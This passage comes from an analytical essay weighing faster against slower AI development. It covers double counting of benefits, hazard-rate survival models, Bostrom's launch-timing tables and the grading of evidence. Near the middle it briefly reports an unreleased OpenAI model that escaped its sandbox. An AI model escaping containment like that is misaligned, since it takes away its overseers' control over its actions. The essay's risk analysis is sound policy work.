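Fine particles may account for less of the real benefit than these figures suggest, because EPA knows how to value deaths from particles but often can't value the harm from mercury and other toxic pollutants. Once an agency has shown that the benefits it can measure exceed the costs, it also has little reason to measure the rest.

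Some critics say EPA counts particle reductions twice, because other rules already require them. They are right if EPA credits a new rule with a reduction that firms would have made anyway. The analyst has to assume that firms will obey every existing rule, including those that haven't taken full effect, and then count only what the new rule adds.

She also has to predict how firms will react. Suppose an old rule requires a power station to remove 100 tonnes of particles a year, and it does so with filters. A new mercury rule makes it install equipment that happens to remove another 30 tonnes. If *f* is the number of tonnes the filters remove, the station now removes

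*f* + 30.

If the station keeps running its filters as before, it removes 130 tonnes and the new rule has a co-benefit of 30 tonnes. But the old rule still requires only 100, so the station could save money by running the filters less, until they remove only 70. Particle pollution would then be the same as before, and the co-benefit would be zero. Economists call this regulatory rebound. If the filters remove 90 tonnes, the total is 120 and the co-benefit is 20.

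### Leaving out real benefits

Leaving out the 30 extra tonnes when the station actually removes them is as much a mistake as counting them twice. In 2020, EPA withdrew its finding that regulating mercury from power stations was "appropriate and necessary". It did so by excluding the benefits of fewer fine particles, which were the vast majority of the benefits it had valued in dollars.

The usual defence of excluding the benefits of removing particles is that it would be cheaper to regulate particles directly. Aldy and colleagues show that this is true only if one ignores mercury, because firms would save money by removing less of it while removing the same amount of particles. EPA also didn't pursue direct regulation. Three weeks before it withdrew the mercury finding, it proposed not to tighten its limits on fine particles.

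EPA was also inconsistent, because it excluded a co-benefit that supported more rules but relied on one that supported fewer. In 2019 it proposed dropping separate limits on methane from oil and gas wells because its limits on other gases already reduced methane. Rascoff and Revesz had criticized this kind of one-sidedness.

EPA went further in its January 2026 analysis of a rule for gas turbines, where it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including avoided deaths. It said its earlier figures were more precise than the evidence supported, and that it would still estimate emissions.

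The earlier figures were uncertain. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study of nine EPA air-pollution rules in which the 90% range for each rule included zero lives saved. That uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. If an analysis gives the industry's costs in dollars but no dollar value for the deaths avoided, anyone who subtracts one total from the other is valuing the prevention of those deaths at zero.

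### Protection that already exists

The test for particle filters works for AI too. Suppose a severe pandemic would have a 1.0% chance of happening each year if nobody did anything to prevent it. Existing programmes, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles of masks, cut the chance to 0.6%. A new AI capability would cut it further, to 0.5%. The benefit of AI is

0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points a year.

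Someone who compares the world with AI to a world without any defences would credit AI with removing 0.5 points of risk, but the existing programmes account for 0.4 of them. If the health ministry claims its 0.4 points and an AI company claims 0.5, their claims add up to 0.9 points of a 1.0-point risk, although half of the risk remains.

The error can easily reverse a decision. Suppose getting the capability one year sooner adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an equally deadly AI catastrophe. Speeding up looks worthwhile if it lowers pandemic risk by 0.5 points, but it increases the overall danger if it lowers pandemic risk by only 0.1 points.

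The opposite mistake is to say that AI adds nothing because biosecurity programmes already exist. In this example, AI removes 0.1 points, and the whole reduction counts even if the company built the AI to write software.

Governments might also react to AI as the power station reacted to its new equipment. If ministers spend less on surveillance because they expect AI to handle the next outbreak, the chance of a pandemic could return to 0.6%. AI would then have saved money without making anyone safer. If they cut too much, the risk could rise above 0.6%.

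### Measures that work only together

The benefit of AI can depend on what else governments do. The table gives the yearly chance of a pandemic in two invented cases. In the first, AI and a government measure partly do the same job. In the second, AI can design a vaccine quickly, but nobody can make it without a spare factory, which is useless without a new vaccine.

| What governments have | Overlapping measures | Measures that work only together |
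|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The other measure only | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| AI only | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.6% |

When the measures overlap, AI alone removes 0.3 points and the other measure alone removes 0.4, but together they remove only 0.5. Adding the separate benefits would count 0.2 points twice.

Neither the vaccine nor the factory lowers the risk on its own, but together they lower it by 0.4 points. The company that built the AI and the owner of the factory can each truthfully say that the risk would be 0.4 points higher without their contribution. But if both include the 0.4 points in their totals, the combined benefit comes to 0.8 points, twice the real one.

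The analyst can avoid this by asking what governments have already decided. If they are going to build the factory anyway, it belongs in the baseline and AI's benefit is the full 0.4. If nobody plans to build it, speeding up AI achieves nothing, so an advocate can't claim the 0.4 without also proposing to pay for the factory. If both decisions are still open, she should judge them as a package, weighing the cost of the factory and the risk from faster AI against a single benefit of 0.4.

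People sometimes want to divide the credit anyway, for example to decide who should receive a prize. One fair method averages each measure's contribution over every order in which the measures could have arrived, which gives AI and the factory 0.2 points each. But these shares are a poor guide to what to do next. If the factory already exists, someone who credits AI with only 0.2 points would underestimate the benefit of building AI by half.

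### Other double counts in the case for speed

Faster AI development should be credited only with benefits that present models wouldn't bring anyway. Suppose developing a vaccine takes 300 days, and laboratories will cut this to 250 as they learn to use today's AI. If the next generation of models would cut it to 230, only 20 of the 70 days saved are a benefit of getting those models sooner. Likewise, if an attacker could do just as much damage with a model that is already available, speeding up the next one hasn't added that danger.

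**An analyst could count the same lives under both growth and safety.** If faster AI raised American incomes by $1 trillion in total, Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint would imply about 9,200 fewer deaths. An analyst comparing lives saved with lives lost can include those avoided deaths. But some of these people would survive because they spent the extra money on new medicines, so she can't also count them in a separate estimate of the lives those medicines save. In a cost-benefit analysis, adding the value of the avoided deaths to the $1 trillion would also count a benefit twice, because the $1 trillion already includes what people gain by spending part of it on their health.

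Forecasts of economic growth can cause a similar problem. A forecast may be higher partly because the forecaster expects AI to prevent the next pandemic and the recession that would follow. Adding the avoided losses to that forecast as a separate benefit would count them twice. The simplest solution is to use growth forecasts that assume no catastrophes, whether AI development is faster or slower, and then count the catastrophes separately.

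**Credit for removing danger that AI created.** In the scenario that Williams and colleagues put to their experts, AI added 0.95 points to the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak, and safeguards removed 0.85 of those points. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but anyone who counts the 0.85-point reduction as a benefit of AI also has to count the 0.95 points as added risk.

An AI-assisted pandemic can also appear in estimates of both AI risk and engineered pandemic risk. Readers can't work out how much the two overlap from Ord's separate figures. The analyst should put each kind of event in one category and keep it there.

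**Extinction counted more than once.** Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century and a 20% chance that a pandemic would, and that neither affects the other. The chance of extinction is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%,

not 50%. In 6% of possible futures both would have happened, but people can die out only once. Eliminating the pandemic risk would therefore lower the total by 14 points instead of 20. People who think AI very likely to cause extinction should expect less benefit from its protection against other threats, because in many futures there would be nobody left to protect. When both risks are 1%, the overlap is only 0.01 points and hardly matters.

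Disasters that people can recover from need different treatment. Two pandemics can kill a million people each, and both tolls count.

An estimate of AI's benefits should account for the chance that AI doesn't work as hoped, but only once. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of working as hoped and reducing pandemic risk by 0.1 percentage points a year, a 30% chance of being harmless but useless against pandemics, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected reduction is 0.06 percentage points a year (0.6 × 0.1), before subtracting the expected harm from a catastrophe. But if the 0.1 was already a forecaster's average over all three outcomes, multiplying it by 60% would count the possibility of failure twice.

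### Matching errors in the case for delay

People who want to slow AI down can make each of these mistakes in reverse.

| Mistake | Example in an argument for delay |
|---|---|
| Claiming credit for what would happen anyway | Counting safety research that a company had already planned and paid for |
| Counting one harm under several names | Entering the same attack under stolen models, misuse and loss of control |
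| Ignoring how others react | Assuming that rivals stop working because the leader has paused |
| Counting only the good outcome | Assuming that researchers and governments will use every extra month well |
| Leaving out a side effect | Ignoring the pandemics that AI might have prevented in the meantime |

The easiest mistake to make is probably counting the same risk under two categories. If a forecaster estimates that a year's delay would lower the total risk from AI by 1 percentage point, that figure already includes misuse, so an analyst can't add another 0.3 points for the attacks that the delay would prevent. She can add estimates for misuse and loss of control only if the forecasters were asked about each one separately.

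Deciding what would have happened anyway is harder. Anthropic moved employees to safety-related work when it postponed its next model. What they achieve counts as a benefit of the delay only if Anthropic would not have moved them without it.

Researchers and governments might also waste a delay. If a well-used year would lower AI risk by 1 percentage point and a wasted year would not lower it at all, a 60% chance of using the year well gives an expected reduction of 0.6 percentage points. And if slower AI development costs Americans $1 trillion in income, the 9,200 deaths that an advocate of speed would claim to prevent should be counted as deaths caused by the delay.

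## Combining the estimates in a timing calculation

After counting each effect exactly once, an analyst can add them up, but delay affects state risks and transition risks differently. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates with every year of waiting. People face a transition risk, such as switching on the first superintelligence, only once, however long they wait, and they can lower it if they use the time well.

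### From hazard rates to a chance of survival

A hazard rate can change from year to year. If it is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … For small hazards, 1 − *h* is almost exactly e^(−*h*), so

chance of survival = e^−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …).

The sum in brackets is the cumulative risk. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for 50 years and 0.2% for the next 50. The cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

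If the hazard never falls, then however small it is, the sum grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Humanity can hope for a very long future only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

### Moving faster through dangerous levels

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this formula to ask whether faster technological progress makes extinction more likely. They begin by assuming that the hazard depends only on the level of technology.

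Suppose technology has to pass through a dangerous level, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and then a very dangerous level, with a hazard of 0.3%, before it becomes safe. At the present pace, the dangerous level lasts 40 years and the very dangerous one 20. The cumulative risk is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, so the chance of survival is 90.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts half as long, the cumulative risk is 0.05, and the chance of survival is 95.1%.

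In year 25, the hazard is 0.3% on the faster path and still 0.1% on the slower one. The slower path reaches the 0.3% level later but stays there twice as long. Stopping at that level permanently would be even worse, because a catastrophe would eventually happen.

The result can reverse if the hazard also depends on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard at each level rise with speed raised to some power, ζ. Since the time spent at each level is proportional to 1 ÷ speed, cumulative risk is proportional to

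speed^ζ ÷ speed = speed^(ζ − 1).

In the example, doubling the speed cuts the cumulative risk from 0.10 to 0.05 if ζ is 0, leaves it at 0.10 if ζ is 1, and raises it to 0.20 if ζ is 2. In the last case, the chance of survival falls to 82%. A value of 1 fits a series of risky experiments if each is just as dangerous whether scientists run one a year or ten. The economist Chad Jones has modelled technology this way, and in his models speed doesn't affect the total risk, although stopping before the next experiment does. The view that AI companies skip tests when they hurry implies that ζ is above 1, at least for AI.

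Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that weighs safety against consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they accept stricter, more expensive safety measures. The hazard rises for a while, then falls. In their illustration, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

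With such a government, faster progress can lower the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1, partly because some safety measures cover many dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens, for instance, protects people from every laboratory in the area, however many there are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that other measures, such as safety equipment, must be repeated for each laboratory.

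These results apply only loosely to AI because they assume that all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast other technology advances. If the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance falls to zero. Speeding up AI while laws and safety research continue at their old pace is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration.

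They also warn that their result is "not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate more strictly.

### A test for one speed-up

To judge a proposal that would bring an AI capability forward by *T* years, an analyst can calculate

net fall in risk = *T* × (*h*₁*r*₁ + *h*₂*r*₂ + …) − *A* − *M*.

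Each *h* is the yearly hazard from one danger, and each *r* is the share of that hazard that AI would remove. *A* is the rise in AI transition risk from going faster, and *M* is any added risk from misuse that the other terms don't include. If the result is negative, going faster makes people less safe. Simple addition is accurate enough when the risks are a few per cent or less, but every term has to refer to the same scale of harm.

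Take some hypothetical inputs. The speed-up is five years. Engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, which is Ord's figure and works out at about 0.034% a year. AI would remove half of that hazard. The existential risk from AI is 10%, going faster raises it by a twentieth, to 10.5%, and misuse adds nothing further. Then

gain = 5 × 0.034% × 0.5 = 0.085 percentage points,

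loss = 10% × 0.05 = 0.5 percentage points.

Going faster therefore raises the total risk by about 0.4 percentage points. To justify this speed-up, an advocate would have to show that losing five years of preparation raises AI risk from 10% to no more than 10.085%, a relative increase of 0.85%.

Adding more dangers to the sum doesn't help much. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war and from climate change at 1 in 1,000 each per century, so five years of perfect protection from either would reduce risk by only 0.005 percentage points. He gives higher estimates for engineered pandemics and other technological dangers, including unforeseen ones. McAleese adds these up to about 8% per century. If AI eliminated all of them, five extra years of protection would reduce risk by about 0.42 percentage points, still less than 0.5.

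The assumed loss is also fairly small. A rise of 0.5 points over five years is 0.1 points a year, a tenth of McAleese's guess.

### Which input decides the sign

The table changes one or two inputs at a time. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive net figure means that going faster lowers total risk.

| Case | Gain from protection | Rise in AI risk | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
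| Starting inputs | 0.085 | 0.5 | −0.415 |
| Pandemic risk and AI risk both 100 times lower | 0.0008 | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| Only pandemic risk 100 times lower | 0.0008 | 0.5 | −0.499 |
| Only AI risk lower, at 0.12% | 0.085 | 0.006 | +0.079 |
| Going faster lowers AI risk by a twentieth | 0.085 | −0.5 | +0.585 |
| The century's pandemic risk falls within ten years | 0.85 | 0.5 | +0.35 |

Dividing both risks by 100 makes the answer 100 times smaller but doesn't change its sign. Someone who thinks all estimates of extinction risk are exaggerated therefore has no particular reason to favour speed. The sign changes if only AI risk is low. The table's 0.12% comes from sceptical forecasters who debated AI with a more worried group, so using it with Ord's pandemic figure combines a sceptic's estimate of AI risk with a pessimist's estimate of pandemic risk. An analyst who does this should have a reason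 for trusting different people about each risk.

The result depends most on how speed affects AI risk. If a faster timeline lowers AI risk by a twentieth instead of raising it by a twentieth, the result changes by one percentage point, about twelve times the whole gain from pandemic protection. Better estimates of how many pandemics AI could prevent would do little to settle the question unless AI risk is very low.

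The last row is the best case for speed. If engineered pathogens will be extremely dangerous for one decade, and AI would protect people during five years of it, the gain is ten times as large. Bostrom made the same argument about nanotechnology in 2003. But AI may be the reason that decade is so dangerous. In that case, getting AI sooner also brings forward part of the danger, and an added misuse risk of 0.35 points would cancel the gain.

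### Does AI end the danger?

The test counts protection only for the years gained, but those years are a gain only if the protection lasts. Suppose AI-designed defences work against engineered pathogens for ten years, after which attackers find ways round them. Defences that arrive in 2030 protect people until 2040, and defences that arrive in 2035 protect them until 2045. People get ten years of protection either way, so if the hazard is constant, the speed-up provides no extra protection.

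McAleese derives lasting safety from his definition of an aligned superintelligence as "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". But a superintelligence with that power might still leave some risks in place if, for example, a government refused to let an AI inspect its laboratories, or if rival countries each had a superintelligence that obeyed only them.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the wider idea that the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils", which humanity would either fail to survive or leave behind. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the period to end and finds all of them weak.

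One reason given for expecting extinction risk to fall sharply is that people will become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how ordinary improvements in education or government would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes. But the people most worried about extinction consider these a tiny part of the danger.

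The reason for expecting risk to fall that Thorstad takes most seriously is that richer societies will spend more on safety. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, consumption caused the danger. Thorstad objected that most of the danger comes from advances in technology, such as synthetic biology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, the danger comes from technology itself, and they think the model withstands this criticism. It doesn't answer another of Thorstad's objections, that countries spend too little on global safety because most of the benefit goes to others. The newer model still assumes that governments choose the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result may not hold if governments don't.

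Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that AI will end the danger, so he hasn't refuted it. But if he is right about the other three arguments, people who expect lasting safety have to rely almost entirely on AI to provide it.

His calculations also weaken the usual case for delay. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century forever, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one, so an AI catastrophe would destroy much less than it would if humanity could expect to last millions of years. He calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, but only 0.4 centuries if the danger lasts twenty. Advocates of delay who appeal to a vast future therefore also have to assume that the danger will end.

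### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% came from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about how long to wait. In his models for this, people keep dying at a constant rate until the launch, and each year of safety work lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone by a fixed percentage.

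The table shows some of the optimal waiting times Bostrom calculated under three further assumptions: life after a successful launch is twice as good, people discount the future by 3% a year, and they value each extra year of life slightly less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
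| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months | 1 year |

The longest waits come when AI is very dangerous and safety research is slow but not useless. If research is very fast, it soon achieves most of what it can, so a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting adds little safety, and people die in the meantime.

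Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. Once someone has built a system ready to become superintelligent, researchers can test that system and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety research then moves very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years just before launch. It can even be worth hurrying beforehand to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

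Hurrying makes sense only if such a burst of progress occurs, and Bostrom assumes its size without measuring it. His models also assume that all the danger comes at release. But OpenAI had not released the model that escaped its sandbox in 2026, so a pause before release may come too late.

Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom somewhat favours a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months. In a close race, a company might hurry as he suggests and then find that it couldn't pause without falling behind. He also warns that a government pause could backfire by coming too early and using up people's patience, pushing the work into military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban.

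### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and mostly leave out what they want. He doubts that the average person would risk dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, whatever the odds. Others in the LessWrong discussion added that parents want their children to outlive them and that many people simply want humanity to continue.

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, so it is worth working out what follows from it. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it doesn't justify treating the launch dates in his tables as policy advice.

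One commenter imagined an AI that would kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42, so this would pass Bostrom's simplest test, though most people would find it monstrous. An average of life-years doesn't reflect who dies or whether they agreed to the gamble.

Another commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that this changed Bostrom's results greatly. For example, suppose AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch at once. If people will give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they can wait about six and a half years, which halves the risk to 5%.

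Several commenters thought he gave too little attention to other ways of extending life. He agrees that a treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait. If deaths from ageing were to fall by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year delay than during a ten-year delay at today's death rates.

### Deaths from ageing and the end of humanity

Curing ageing would save lives without making extinction less likely. An analyst who wants to count both lives saved and reductions in extinction risk therefore has to decide how many ordinary deaths she would accept to lower that risk.

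One way to combine the estimates is to count only expected deaths among people alive now. At ordinary death rates, about 310 million people, or nearly 4% of the world's population, die in five years. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a five-year delay has to lower AI risk by nearly four percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. McAleese's guess of one point a year would be just enough.

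Bostrom's basic model is less favourable to delay because it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen so that people have 40 years left on average. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies.

The choice of death rate has a large effect on how long to wait. Let *p* be the current AI risk, *q* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *h* the yearly chance of dying, or of going extinct, from something else first. Waiting a little longer lowers AI risk at a rate of *q* × *p*. It costs *h* × (1 − *p*), because missing the launch is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens at

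*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *q*).

(For people alive now, Bostrom's formula subtracts the small death rate that remains after a successful launch from the *h* on top.)

The table applies this to an AI risk that starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, so *q* is about 0.105. It assumes that AI would permanently end the dangers in the last two rows.

| What counts as the cost of waiting | *h* per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait |
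|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive now, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | None |
| Deaths of people alive now, at the actual rate | 0.75% | 6% | About 5 years |
| Existential catastrophe from other new technologies, from Ord's figures | 0.08% | 0.8% | About 24 years |
| Existential catastrophe from nature, war and climate change, from McAleese's total | 0.003% | 0.03% | About 56 years |

All four rows describe the same AI. Someone who cares only about people alive today would launch at once or within a few years, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait for decades. If the hazard from other technologies tripled to 0.25% a year, the 24-year wait would shrink to about 14 years, which is a large change but much smaller than the effect of deciding whose deaths to count.

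McAleese also suggested that humanity could wait a thousand years without much added risk if nature, war and climate change were the only other dangers. By his own numbers that is too long, because he expects alignment research to bring AI risk close to zero in about 50 years. The remaining 950 years would barely reduce AI risk and would add nearly three percentage points of other risk.

Many supporters of delay regard the deaths of people alive now as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* lays out that reasoning but disputes that it is supported by utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. The reasoning may not hold if AI systems survive humanity and have lives worth counting, because human extinction then wouldn't leave an empty future.

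### Growth as the benefit

In Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarizes it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner chooses how long to run it. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

Economists often measure this with a number, γ, and write the value of a year with consumption *C* as

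*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ),

or the natural logarithm of *C* if γ is 1. Here *C* is 1 when life is only just worth living. Suppose people now consume nine times that amount, which is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. The largest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting is

1 − *u*(9) ÷ *u*(90).

That is 51% if γ is 1, 10% if it is 2, and 1.2% if it is 3. With a high γ, people already have most of what money can give them, so becoming much richer isn't worth much danger.

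Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because the value of each extra healthy year falls more slowly than the value of each extra dollar. This brings his result closer to Bostrom's.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to let the planner pause AI and work on safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. The code had returned choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

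The result also depends on how much weight future generations get. Suppose γ is 2 and a speed-up makes everyone ten times richer ten years sooner. Each of those ten years is about 11% better than it would have been, for a total gain of about 1.1 years of life at today's standard. That gain justifies an added extinction risk of up to about 2.5% if only the next 40 years count, but only up to about 0.01% if the next 10,000 years count equally.

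## What evidence is needed, and how to decide without it

The break-even test shows how large each risk has to be to change a decision, but not whether the estimates put into it are reliable. The formula treats a frequency drawn from centuries of epidemics the same way as a guess made on a podcast. An analyst therefore has to grade the evidence for each of the claim's four premises separately.

### Grades of evidence

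| Premise | Strong evidence | Moderate evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other catastrophes are likely enough to matter | Observed frequencies of the same kind of event | Structured forecasts by people with a scored record, or frequencies extended to larger events | One author's judgement, or a list of near misses |
| AI would make them rarer or less deadly | Randomized trials, or outbreak records from similar places with and without AI | Realistic exercises with a comparison group | Demonstrations, single patients and company forecasts |
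| Getting AI sooner would bring the protection sooner | Past cases in which an earlier model led to protection that people received earlier | A schedule showing which stages AI would shorten and which it wouldn't | The assumption that everything else moves with AI's arrival date |
| The protection outweighs the AI risk that speed adds | Independent estimates that agree, use records of real incidents and come from people with no stake in the answer | Forecasts of AI risk on a stated fast and a stated slow timeline, from a mixed panel | A single figure for total AI risk, or an estimate by a company or campaigner |

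The claim requires all four premises to hold, so it is less certain than the weakest of them. If the premises are independent, and an analyst is 90% sure of each of the first three and 30% sure of the fourth, she should be about 22% sure of the claim. Even perfect evidence on asteroids and vaccines could raise that only to 30%.

The evidence on hazards ranges from strong, for asteroids and ordinary epidemics, to weak, for engineered pathogens. There is moderate evidence that AI helps with some stages of fighting natural disease, but very little that it would prevent a nuclear war. The last two premises have weaker support. Nobody has measured how much sooner protection arrives when an AI model arrives earlier, and in the best forecasts of AI risk at two speeds, the assumed level of AI ability also differed.

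People without a stake in the answer are hard to find, since AI companies and safety researchers both have one. An analyst might give extra weight to people who argue against their own interest, such as the head of an AI company who wants to slow down, though that interest can be hard to judge. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, acknowledges that his calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture, on the grounds that the rules would protect his company from competitors.

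Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Amodei has proposed them for every leading developer, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. If they recorded which tests a hurried team skipped and what went wrong afterwards, researchers would have data on how speed affects risk. The evaluators would still depend on the company for access, so they would need the right to publish unwelcome findings.

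### What nobody can learn from a short record

A record with no catastrophes gives a rough upper limit on the risk. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of *n* years without the event is about e^(−*hn*), which falls below 5% once *h* is greater than 3 ÷ *n*. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the 81 years since 1945, so a hazard above 3.7% a year is unlikely. But the superforecasters' estimate from the 2022 tournament was about 70 times lower than that, and 81 years is too short to distinguish between those two rates. We have no years of experience with superintelligence, so this method can't set a limit on its risk.

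Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so by the same formula the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 100,000 a year. That limit may be too low, because we could only make this estimate if humans had survived.

Forecasters can build a record on short-term questions, but forecasts of rare events take very long to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of the disasters happen, it takes about 300 of these forecasts before the record counts strongly against the second forecaster. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions of all kinds by 2025.

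Another method is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors multiply. Someone who overestimates each of five steps by 50% gets an answer 7.6 times too high. Her estimate also leaves out any route to disaster she didn't think of.

When a risk estimate is very low, the chance that it is mistaken can add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. That chance adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times the calculated figure. All these methods are more useful for comparing two paths than for measuring either one, because some errors affect both paths and cancel out.

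### Amodei's forecast about infectious disease

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expected one result to be "reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease". In a footnote, he made an exception for fast-evolving infections, such as the drug-resistant strains that circulate in hospitals.

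His main argument is that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool, so more intelligence would have helped. The argument is reasonable, but discoveries that only needed a clever idea are easier to remember than ones that needed a ten-year experiment.

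Amodei limited his claims to a world in which everything goes right, and his timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives. He admitted that his predictions were "not based on any rigorous methodology". Whether a disease disappears worldwide would depend on poverty and inequality as well as science.

He also left out most of what someone would need to argue for speed. The word "natural" excludes engineered pathogens, which are probably the larger existential danger. He didn't estimate how much AI would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe or how much it would add. He saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would by its nature favour peace, so the essay gives little support to the idea that AI would prevent nuclear war. He did want democracies to build AI quickly, but mainly to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

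Some evidence has arrived since. In June 2026, Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* reported that people had received a vaccine designed entirely by AI, developed at the University of Cambridge to work against a range of coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and COVID-19. According to Medical Daily's *Breakthrough in Vaccine Science* (2026), the first human trial found it safe and detected an immune response. That is a good sign, but a larger trial is needed to show whether the vaccine prevents illness.

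The second case concerns the infections that Amodei thought might be hardest. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) describes how the start-up Radical Numerics used AI to design a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria, for a patient whose *E. coli* infection had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages. A single case can show that such a treatment is possible, but not how often it works.

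It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast. In 2024 he said the whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which means between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates.

The main obstacle to his forecast is the time it takes to get drugs through regulation. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, and that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. At that pace, a drug must enter the process by 2028 or 2029 to reach patients by 2036. To reach them by 2031, it would have had to enter before he published the forecast. He expects very effective treatments to go through faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, so the forecast could still come true,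 but earlier protection would then depend on regulators as well as on AI.

By the table's standard, a forecast from the head of an AI company is weak evidence for the second premise, even for natural disease alone. The vaccine trial and the single patient add only a little. The forecast is also weak evidence for the third premise, and it doesn't address the fourth. Amodei evidently doesn't think the benefits settle how fast to develop AI, because he repeated the disease forecast at the start of the essay in which he called for slower development.

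### A prohibition with no price attached

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to ban work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

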